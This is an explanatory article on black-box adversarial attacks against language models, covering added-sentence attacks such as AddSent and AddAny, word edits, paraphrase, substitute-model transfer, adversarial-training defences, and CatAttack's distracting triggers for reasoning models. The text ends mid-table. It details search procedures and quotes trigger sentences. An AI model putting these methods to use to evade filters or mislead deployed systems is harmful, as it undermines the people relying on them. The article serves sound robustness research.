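# Black-box adversarial attacks on language models: concatenation, edit and paraphrase adversaries

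## What a black-box attack on text is, and the three main families

In a black-box adversarial attack on a language model, an attacker who cannot see inside the model tries to make it err by changing only its input text. People who read the altered text still get the right answer. Researchers mount such attacks partly to find out whether a high test score reflects a real ability to handle language or only a match with surface patterns, and partly to learn how someone could evade spam and abuse filters.

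Adversarial attacks are older than today's language models. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the simple classifiers in spam filters in 2004, and against neural networks for images in 2013. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, extended the idea to neural networks for text by adding distracting sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs. NIST classes all of these as evasion attacks, which act on a trained model, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training data.

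### Why text leaves little room for invisible noise

The altered input is the adversarial example. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give the usual formal statement. Let f be the model under attack, the victim, and let x be an input to which it gives the label l. The attacker looks for a new input x′ that

minimises ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′ and l′ ≠ l,

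where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The formula leaves out one condition, which is that l must still be the correct label for x′. Otherwise an attacker could rewrite a glowing review as a hostile one and count the model's correct change of label as a success. Jia and Liang therefore require examples to be valid: a person would still give the answer that the test counts as correct.

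The formula works almost unchanged for images. A pixel is a number, so an attacker can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, and the gradient (the slope of the model's error with respect to each pixel) gives the direction to shift them. Text consists of separate symbols, with no halfway point between "good" and "bad". According to Belinkov and Glass, this makes it unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and it means an attacker cannot compute a gradient with respect to a discrete word.

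Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) add two practical obstacles in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the early work. The first is that readers easily spot a changed letter or word, and a spelling checker may undo the change before the text reaches the model. The second is that a small edit can change the meaning of a text far more than altering one pixel changes what an image shows. Deleting one "not", for example, can reverse the verdict of a review.

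So attackers on text usually allow visible changes, provided that the right answer stays the same. To keep x′ near x, they count edits or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Some changes can still be invisible, because computer text can contain characters that display as nothing and others that look identical to a familiar letter. TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, includes one that uses such characters.

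### What the attacker can get from the victim

A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs of the victim, the model under attack, and some victims' outputs reveal much more than others. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. Each input the attacker sends to the victim while searching for a successful attack is called a query.

| Access | What comes back | Other names in the literature |
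|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing before the final test | Model-independent attack |
| Label-only | The final answer | Hard-label, decision-based |
| Score access | A probability for each possible answer | Soft-label, score-based |
| Substitute model | Whatever the attacker needs to train an imitation | Transfer-based attack |

Jia and Liang's attacks already came in versions for the first three rows of this table.

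The step from labels to scores matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that an attacker wants to know which word of a ten-word review a sentiment classifier depends on most. With score access, the attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, give this difference as the common measure of a word's importance:

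importance of word w = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text without w).

Eleven queries give a complete ranking. With label-only access, most of those deletions leave the label unchanged, so the attacker learns very little until one flips it.

Yet label-only access is probably the more realistic assumption. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, an early paper on the subject, argued that real applications seldom expose their scores; the point in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) still motivates current work. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, start from it and state the attacker's problem in full. Given a text X with the correct label y, find an X′ such that

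- f(X′) ≠ y,
- the share of changed words is at most ρ,
- the similarity of X′ to X is at least τ, and
- the number of queries is at most B.

Loosening any of the three limits makes the attack easier. The similarity limit relies on an automatic measure, and a high score makes it likely but not certain that X′ is valid.

An attacker without access to the victim model's gradients can train a substitute model to imitate the victim, attack the substitute with white-box methods, and try the resulting examples on the victim. Examples that also fool the victim are said to transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced this method, using synthetic inputs labelled by the victim to train the substitute. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. NIST describes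 the queries in this line of work as score-based, but the follow-up study, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports that labels were enough.

An attacker can build the substitute without querying the victim. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on the image-recognition service Clarifai that used several models trained on public data. Only 18% of its targeted examples, those meant to produce one particular wrong label, transferred. All these figures come from image classifiers, so they show that the method can work but are weak evidence of how well it works on text.

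Papers define "black-box" differently, so a result with that label may rest on thousands of probability readings or on none. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies the term both to hard-label attacks, which see only the model's final predictions, and to soft-label attacks, which see its probability scores. Li and colleagues reserve "black-box" for the first kind and call the second "grey-box". NIST uses "grey-box" for attackers with partial inside knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

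### The tasks under attack

Four tasks account for much of the research.

In **extractive question answering**, the model receives a passage and a question and must return a stretch of words from the passage. The standard test in early work was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles.

In **sentiment classification** the model assigns a text, often a film or restaurant review, to a class such as positive or negative.

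In **natural language inference**, the model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the cello" entails "A woman is making music", but it neither entails nor contradicts "The woman is a good cellist".

An attacker on a classifier only has to change a label. In machine translation, the output is a whole sentence and several different sentences may be correct, so the attacker must first decide what counts as an error. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, found no standard goals for tasks of this kind.

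### Concatenation, edit and paraphrase

Zhang and colleagues sort black-box attacks mainly by what the attacker does to the text. A concatenation adversary adds text without changing the original. An edit adversary inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces individual characters or words. A paraphrase adversary rewords a whole sentence or question while keeping its meaning. An invented example shows all three applied to the same input, with the changes in bold.

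| Attack | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maria Lund designed the Halden bridge. It opened in 1931. | Who designed the Halden bridge? |
| Concatenation | Maria Lund designed the Halden bridge. It opened in 1931. **Peter Voss designed the Torvik tunnel.** | Who designed the Halden bridge? |
| Edit | Maria Lund designed the Halden bridge. It opened in 1931. | Who **desigend** the Halden **brigde**? |
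| Paraphrase | Maria Lund designed the Halden bridge. It opened in 1931. | **Whose design is the Halden bridge?** |

The correct answer is "Maria Lund" in every row. The attacker succeeds if the victim answers "Peter Voss" in the concatenation row or gives any wrong answer in the other two.

The survey announces five groups of black-box attacks and then describes six. The remaining three are small:

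- **GAN-based** attacks use a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learns to produce realistic data: the attacker converts the input into a point in a numerical space, tries neighbouring points, and turns each back into text until the victim errs.
- **Substitution** attacks work through a substitute model, and the name has nothing to do with substituting words; the survey's one example is an attack on a malware detector.
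- **Reprogramming** attacks learn a change to the input that makes the victim perform another task altogether, such as classifying names with a model built to classify questions.

These labels describe the attacker's search method or goal, so they don't match a grouping by how the text is changed. For example, the GAN-based method in the survey produces a rewritten sentence, and Li and colleagues classify it as paraphrasing.

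### Oversensitivity and overstability

A victim model can fail in two opposite ways, and Jia and Liang based their attack on the difference. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning of the input has not changed, as when an image classifier relabels a picture after a little invisible noise is added. An overstable model fails to notice a change of wording that changes the meaning. Jia and Liang illustrate this with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which share most of their words but state different facts. A model that treats the sentence about Tadakatsu as an answer to a question about Tesla is overstable.

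Edit and paraphrase attacks mostly test for oversensitivity, since they keep the meaning fixed and check whether the answer changes. Concatenation attacks in Jia and Liang's style test for overstability. The sentence about Peter Voss is worded like the question about the Halden bridge but concerns a tunnel in a different place, so a victim model that returns his name has in effect treated the two as the same structure.

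This pairing is only approximate. If the added text has nothing in common with the question, a changed answer suggests oversensitivity to clutter more than confusion between similar sentences. Edits can also test for overstability. If an edit changes "bridge" to "tunnel" in the invented question, the original passage no longer contains an answer, so a victim that still returns "Maria Lund" is overstable. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on dialogue systems that used both kinds of edit. Some, such as transposing neighbouring words, should not have changed the reply, while others, such as adding a negation or replacing a word with its opposite, should have.

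Li and colleagues call an example "obstinate" when its correct label changes but the victim model's prediction does not. They also cite a finding that adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, can leave the model vulnerable to obstinate ones. This is a reason to be wary of any single robustness score, because a model that ignored its input would never be oversensitive, meaning that it would never change its prediction when the correct label stayed the same.

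### Sorting by unit, and sorting by component

Many papers sort attacks by the unit of text they change. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that write peer reviews, picks its methods from the character, word and sentence levels. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) adds phrases and mixtures of levels. This scheme is easy to apply, and it usefully separates misspellings from synonyms, which the 2019 survey groups under "edit". The two need different safeguards because readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, while a replacement word must itself have the right meaning.

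*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) classes both paraphrasing and the insertion of distracting content as sentence-level attacks. This grouping is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model is oversensitive or overstable, because they need to keep the two kinds of attack separate.

TextAttack instead breaks each attack into four parts: a goal function, which determines whether the attack has succeeded; a transformation, which generates altered texts; constraints, which reject unacceptable ones; and a search method, which selects what to try next. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on an English-to-German translation system. The input is "Save me it's over 100°F", and the goal is to make "22°C" appear in the German. The permitted transformation is to replace a token, a unit of text such as a word or number. Replacing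 100°F with 102°F produces the target output, but whether this counts as a success depends on the constraints. The altered text is acceptable if it only has to look unsuspicious, but not if it has to keep the original meaning, because the temperature has changed.

Roth and colleagues object to sorting whole attacks into categories because many differ in a single component, so a trivial change can move an attack from one category to another. Two well-known attacks in TextAttack's list partly support this objection. TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues both replace words with near neighbours in the same type of embedding, but they search differently. TextFooler ranks words by importance and works down the ranking, while the Alzantot attack uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising candidates. Some of their constraints also differ.

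The three families are kinds of transformation. The level of access is a property of the search method, and validity depends on the constraints. The families are still useful because the kind of transformation indicates how validity is likely to fail. An added sentence may contradict the original passage, a synonym may fit the wrong sense of a word, and a paraphrase may change the original meaning.

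### Where the families blur

Synonym replacement is a borderline case between an edit and a paraphrase. "Who planned the Halden bridge?" differs from the original question by one word, and Zhang and colleagues would call it an edit, but the attacker is trying to express the same meaning in other words, as a paraphrase does. The survey lists under "edit" a perturbation named paraphrasing, which replaces words with their paraphrases. The same category includes Pick-n-Plug, which inserts sentences from one question-answering task into a story from another without changing the correct answers. Pick-n-Plug is hard to distinguish from concatenation, except that the sentences need not go at the end.

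Li and colleagues divide attacks differently, into character editing, word substitution, paraphrasing and universal perturbations, which are fixed phrases that mislead a victim model on many inputs. They have no separate group for concatenation, and they list Jia and Liang's altered version of SQuAD among datasets that test for bias.

Sentence structure is a workable way to distinguish edits from paraphrases. Roth and colleagues note that attacks on individual tokens leave a document's rough syntax in place, so synonym replacement is a limited form of paraphrase that changes one word at a time. A full paraphrase can restructure the sentence. This difference affects how the size of a change can be measured. Chen and colleagues compare the original and altered texts word by word, in order, which works for synonym replacement but not for a paraphrase, where the fifth word of one version may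 have no counterpart in the fifth place of the other. Their measure also counts an appended sentence as no change, because every original word stays where it was.

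## Sentences added to Wikipedia paragraphs: AddSent and AddAny

In 2017, Jia and Liang halved the average score of sixteen question-answering systems by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. They tested the systems on SQuAD, where the best system then scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. They suspected that the 84.7 overstated the system's ability. Many SQuAD questions can be answered by simply looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, close to words that also appear in the question.

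In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the system reads a paragraph about quarterbacks and has to say which one was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The BiDAF ensemble, a strong system of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, it answered "Jeff Dean".

The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Precision P is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, recall R is the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains, and

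F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos", the answer "Broncos" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Its F1 score is 2/3, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

### When an added sentence is fair

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function that turns one test example into another. An example consists of a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. Their adversaries append a sentence s and leave the rest alone:

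(p, q, a) → (p + s, q, a).

The victim's score under attack is its average F1 on the new examples. An example is valid if and only if the added sentence s does not contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang call such a sentence compatible. In the invented passage about the Halden bridge, "Peter Voss designed the Torvik tunnel" is compatible with the correct answer, "Maria Lund". "Peter Voss designed the Halden bridge" contradicts that answer, so a victim that answered "Peter Voss" after reading it would not be clearly wrong.

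The added sentence goes at the end of the paragraph because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Jia and Liang describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary, but it mattered a great deal once researchers began to train models on the altered paragraphs.

### AddSent: a sentence that resembles the question

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, builds its sentence in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

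1. **Alter the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of word relations. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in GloVe, a set of word embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the attack leaves the example as it was.
2. **Choose a fake answer.** Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and assigned one fixed fake answer to each. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
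3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 hand-written grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Repair and filter.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then discard any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible.

AddSent tries each surviving version on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it needs label-only access and at most a few queries. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one surviving version at random and needs no access to the model.

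The first step is mainly what keeps the sentence compatible, since a statement about NBC's foreign distribution cannot answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. It can fail when the replacement word means nearly the same as the original. Jia and Liang read 100 of the cases in which AddSent had defeated the BiDAF ensemble and found one such failure, in which the program replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven of the added sentences had minor grammatical errors.

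### AddAny: a search for ten words

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be grammatical. It appends ten words and searches for the ten that do the most damage.

The search starts from a random selection of the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts. It then visits the ten positions in random order. For each position it assembles a pool of candidates, made up of 20 random common words and every word in the question. It tries each candidate there, with the other nine words held fixed, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1:

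expected F1 = Σ P(â) × F1(â, a),

where the sum runs over all the answers â that the victim might give and P(â) is the probability that the victim assigns to each.

AddAny needs score access to compute the expected F1. Swapping one of the ten words seldom changes the victim's top answer, but it lowers the expected F1 if it shifts any probability away from the correct answer.

The search makes up to six passes, called epochs, over the ten positions. It stops early if the victim's top answer shares no word with the correct one. If the first three epochs fail, the search adds four new random sequences and improves all five in parallel. With a ten-word question, each pool holds about 30 candidates, so one epoch for one sequence takes about 300 queries and a search that never succeeds takes about 5,400. Jia and Liang kept the total manageable by testing on 1,000 randomly chosen questions.

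AddCommon runs the same search but leaves the question's words out of the pools. Neither attack has a safeguard against contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang relied on the added text being gibberish, and they found no contradictions in 100 of AddAny's successes against the BiDAF ensemble.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the attacks using four systems, the single and ensemble versions of two neural networks named BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained copies of a network.

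| Attack | Text added | Access | Average F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Score | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | No queries | about 43 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Label-only | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Score | 6.7 |

Most of AddAny's strength comes from words borrowed from the question, since the same search without them leaves the average at 46.1. Even so, ten common words unrelated to the question lower the systems' average by almost 30 points.

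Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve systems they had not used during development. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The two versions of a system called Mnemonic Reader scored highest under the attack, at about 46. Jia and Liang did not run AddAny on the twelve additional systems because some of them did not expose their probabilities.

Among the questions that the four main systems first answered exactly right and then got wrong under AddSent, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. This points to overstability, because a system that was merely confused by long paragraphs would have picked wrong phrases from all over the text.

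The questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under attack also fit the explanation that it picks the sentence most like the question. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of these successes and only 11.8% of the failures. AddSent changes at least one word of the question to make the added sentence, and in a short question that may remove most of the resemblance. The ensemble also did better when the question shared a phrase with the original paragraph. A four-word phrase appeared in both for 41.5% of successes and 21.0% of failures.

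### Why the human score fell too

Crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original examples and 79.5 on AddSent. If the added sentences misled people as well as models, many of the examples would be unfair.

Most of the loss in human accuracy comes from how AddSent selects its examples. Three crowdworkers answered each version of a question, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer. Because AddSent counts only the worst result among up to five versions, people had up to five chances to make a mistake. Suppose a group of three has a 5% chance of an ordinary error on any version, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in five versions is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if the added sentences have no effect.

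AddOneSent tries only one added sentence per question, and the human score under it was 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points. When people who had first been right gave a wrong answer after the sentence was added, they took that answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison between people and machines, since scoring each reader on the worst of several versions lowers the score of any reader whose answers vary. The sixteen systems lost about 29 points on average under AddOneSent.

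### Transfer between systems

Jia and Liang tested whether adversarial examples transfer between systems by building examples against each of the four main systems and running all four on each set. The table shows each system's F1 score, in bold where the examples were built against that same system.

| Attack and target | Match-LSTM single | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF single | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
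| AddSent, Match-LSTM single | **27.3** | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent, Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 | **29.4** | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent, BiDAF single | 32.7 | 34.8 | **34.3** | 37.4 |
| AddSent, BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | **34.2** |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM single | **7.6** | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 | **11.7** | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny, BiDAF single | 58.4 | 60.5 | **4.8** | 46.4 |
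| AddAny, BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | **2.7** |

AddSent's examples are almost as damaging to other systems as to their target. The average F1 score is 36 on other systems and 31 on the target. For AddAny, the averages are 51 and 7. AddSent prepares its candidate sentences before querying the target, whose responses only affect which of a few candidates it chooses. AddAny fits its ten words to the target's probabilities over hundreds or thousands of queries, and much of what it exploits is specific to that system.

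### Why retraining seemed to work

An obvious defence is to train on altered paragraphs. Running the full attack on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang used only AddSent's first three steps, which don't involve crowdworkers, and retrained BiDAF on the original and altered examples together. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by less than a point.

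They then tried a slightly different attack, AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a system without the extra training. Retraining had apparently taught the system to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

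Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the effects of the added sentence's position and its fake answer. They also built a more varied training set, AddSentDiverse, by inserting the sentence at a random point and drawing the fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger descendant of BiDAF, with altered examples making up a fifth of the training data.

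| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | Sentence moved to the start | Sentence at a random point | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The AddSent-trained system's score fell by almost 28 points when the added sentence was moved to the start, and by another 5 with new fake answers, so the system had learned to rely mainly on the sentence's position. Training on AddSentDiverse removed both weaknesses. Wang and Bansal trace the original problem to SQuAD, where the answer usually lies in a sentence worded like the question, so ordinary training seldom penalises a system for assuming that it always does.

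Every altered test set in Wang and Bansal's comparison contains sentences of AddSent's type, so the system's score of 77 is little evidence of how well it handles gibberish from AddAny. Wang and Bansal also gave the system markers for synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, which raised its AddSent score to 78.9. AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet too, so this improvement may be partly due to the close match between defence and attack.

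Another defence trains the system on small shifts in its word embeddings, calculated from gradients, so no one has to write any sentences. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that this method improves accuracy on ordinary data but concludes that it is not designed to defend against AddSent and AddOneSent. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021), the method raised the F1 score of RoBERTa, a later language model, by about 5 points on both tests.

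### Multiple-choice questions

An extractive question-answering system can return any span of the paragraph as its answer, including part of AddAny's gibberish. A multiple-choice system must pick a listed option, so added words can cause an error only by making a wrong option score higher than the right one.

Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted AddAny to MovieQA, a set of questions about film plots with five options each. They attacked convolutional (CNN) and recurrent (LSTM) neural networks. The search minimised the model's confidence in the correct option and ran for two epochs on 200 questions. They compared three pools of candidate words.

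| Words available to the search | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Common words | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Common and question words | 57.4% | 68.1% |
| Common words, question words and words from the wrong options | 13.6% | 23.2% |

Guessing would give 20%. The search mattered as well as the vocabulary, since adding ten words drawn at random from the largest pool lowered either network's score by less than a point.

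The strongest version also transferred almost perfectly between models. Examples tuned to the LSTM reduced the CNN's accuracy to 21.5%, and examples tuned to the CNN reduced the LSTM's to 22.1%. AddAny had transferred poorly on SQuAD. A likely reason is that words from a wrong option make any word-matching system more likely to choose that option, so the search depends less on the quirks of one network.

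*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) adapts AddSent to RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Because RACE already has wrong options written by people, the attack doesn't need to invent a fake answer. It joins the altered question to one of those options and inserts the result at a random point in the passage. For 28.9% of the questions, the program found no word to replace and added "not" instead.

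### AddAny without the victim's probabilities

AddAny is of little direct use against a system that returns only its answers. To attack such a system, Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, trained a copy of it and ran the search on the copy. The system they attacked was BERT, a widely used language model, fine-tuned on SQuAD.

To build the copy, they took random Wikipedia paragraphs and made nonsense questions by putting a question word such as "where" in front of words sampled from each paragraph. They sent the paragraphs and questions to the victim and trained a second BERT on its answers. With as many queries as SQuAD has training questions, the copy reached 83.6 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 89.9 for the victim.

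Plain AddAny reduced the copy's score to 9.7, but the victim still scored 68.3 on the same examples. Nizar and Kobren compare this problem to overfitting, because the search stops as soon as the copy's top answer is wrong, and the cause may be a flaw that the victim does not share. Their variant, AddAny-kBest, continues until the copy's k most probable answers all have an F1 of zero, or until it runs out of attempts. With this variant, the copy's score was about the same, at 10.9, but the victim's fell to 42.4.

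For comparison, AddSent without its crowdworkers lowered the same victim's score to 53.2, and using whichever of the two attacks worked better on each question lowered it to 31.9. AddAny with access to the victim's probabilities lowered it to 5.9. An attacker who saw only final answers could therefore lower the score a little over half as much as one who saw the probabilities, but would need to make a large batch of queries beforehand.

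### Later systems on the same test

The 2017 scores come from systems that are now obsolete. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, ran a version of AddSentDiverse from the testing toolkit TextFlint on more than 9,000 SQuAD questions. BERT, trained on SQuAD, fell from 87.1 to 32.5. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model given three worked examples in its prompt, fell from 89.6 to 68.0. BERT may have lost much more because systems trained specifically on SQuAD have the most opportunity to learn its shortcuts. An older OpenAI model lost slightly less than GPT-3.5, and Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, also found that more capable models were not always more robust.

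Scores on the released AddOneSent file may understate the attack's effect, because the file apparently includes the unaltered originals. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, and AddOneSent makes one example per question, but Hugging Face, which hosts the test files, lists 1,787 items for AddOneSent and 3,560 for AddSent. A model card in the documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library, gives DeBERTa-v3-large an F1 of 89.4 on AddOneSent and 95.1 on SQuAD. If 1,000 of the 1,787 items are originals, its score on the altered ones is probably nearer 82. The same model scores only 56.6 on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote while testing them against a model.

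In the most recent work on AddSent, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a small model with 110 million parameters. Counting only exact matches as correct, it scored 85.5% on SQuAD and 68.9% on AddSent. After training on one part AddSent to four parts SQuAD, it scored 88.4% on AddSent. Adding a training objective that contrasts the right name or date with others of the same type raised this to 89.9%.

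These figures do not show that the problem is solved. The 1,779 AddSent examples in the training mixture appear to be half of the released test file. That file holds several versions of many questions, so the model may have been trained on one version of a question and tested on another. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh leave testing on other adversarial datasets to future work. Without a test like AddSentMod, their result is open to the same doubt as the 70.4 that BiDAF reached in 2017.

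No frontier model of 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published AddSent score. Related tests suggest that large models resist added text better than the early systems did, but are not immune. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on questions that require several facts. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) had GPT-4 edit passages to mislead language models, and GPT-4's own F1 dropped by 15% on the edited passages. Other researchers have added text to maths problems, where it distracts models that reason step by step.

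*EXCISE* (2026) again adds a single sentence, but to medical multiple-choice questions, and measures which questions are vulnerable. It attacked two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Among questions the models had answered correctly, the added sentence switched the answer to the intended wrong option in 57–78% of cases where the model had been closest to choosing that option, and in 10–25% of cases where it had most strongly favoured the right one.

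## Irrelevant text added to problems for reasoning models

In 2023, Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC, a test that adds irrelevant facts to school maths problems, and the language models of the time solved fewer problems with these additions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning models kept a high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length, so the test had become too easy to reveal much.

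A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often using thousands of tokens, before its final answer. An attacker can therefore try to make the answer wrong or to lengthen the reasoning, which takes more time and money. As with AddSent, the attacker only adds text. But a maths problem usually has no passage from which the model could copy a wrong name, so the added text has to disrupt a calculation.

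### How CatAttack finds its sentences

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences, which they call triggers, that an attacker could add to any maths problem to make a reasoning model err. Their method, CatAttack, searches for triggers on a cheaper model and then tries them on the target reasoning model, because searching on the target directly would be slow and expensive. CatAttack adapts PAIR, a procedure in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model breaks its safety rules.

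1. **Propose.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives a problem, its correct answer and a record of earlier failed attempts. Its instructions are to keep the problem's words and numbers and add a few words before or after them. It also criticises and revises its own draft.
2. **Test on a proxy.** DeepSeek V3 tries to solve the altered problem. It answers without long reasoning and belongs to the same family as the target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.
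3. **Judge.** Another model compares V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times in all.
4. **Transfer.** R1 receives the altered problems that defeated V3.
5. **Filter by hand.** The researchers check whether each altered problem that defeated R1 still means the same, and solve it themselves.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any attack. The search found successful attacks on V3 for 574 of the remaining 1,618 problems, or 35%. R1 then gave wrong answers to 114 of those 574, a transfer rate of 20%. The rate was 50% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. V3 may have had to answer as many as 32,360 altered problems during the search, while R1 had to answer only 574.

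The hand check removed many of the apparent successes. Only 60% of the modified problems were consistent with the originals, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. If both percentages apply to the 114 apparent successes, about 68 were valid and about 55 of those were genuine errors, or 3% of the problems that entered the search. R1 might also have got some of those 55 wrong without the added text. GPT-4o often added misleading numbers that were relevant to the question, despite its instructions. This is not very surprising, because one of the examples in those instructions ends by suggesting a wrong answer.

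### Three sentences for any problem

From the surviving examples, Rajeev and colleagues picked three triggers that did not depend on the problem's content. They added each to 225 problems drawn at random from nine sources and ran each model six times per problem. The table shows how many times more often each model erred with a trigger than without one.

| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
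|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

For R1, the combined error rate was 4.5%, compared with 1.5% without a trigger, or about ten errors versus about three on 225 problems. The combined figure gives the attack three chances at each problem, so "three times" may not be a fair summary. The sentence about cats, which gave the attack its name, had no effect on R1 when used alone, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Rajeev and colleagues call the question about 175 the most effective trigger for all models, but the savings advice caused more errors in the distilled model.

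The question about 175 is also the hardest of the three to call irrelevant. In one published example, R1 correctly calculated the length of a triangle's side as 61. With the question added, it misapplied a theorem, got 94, found that this led to a contradiction, and answered 175 because the problem suggested it. A student who was stuck might do the same. Rajeev and colleagues assume that people ignore the triggers but, unlike Jia and Liang, give no human scores for comparison.

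The savings advice worked differently in another example. R1 had to find the values of k for which a function is not monotonic on a certain interval, which had to lie within the function's domain. With the advice added, R1 noted this condition but wrongly disregarded it. Its written solution contains nothing about savings or 20%.

A trigger can make the response longer even when the answer stays correct. The next table gives the share of responses that exceeded a given multiple of the response length for the unaltered problem.

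| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
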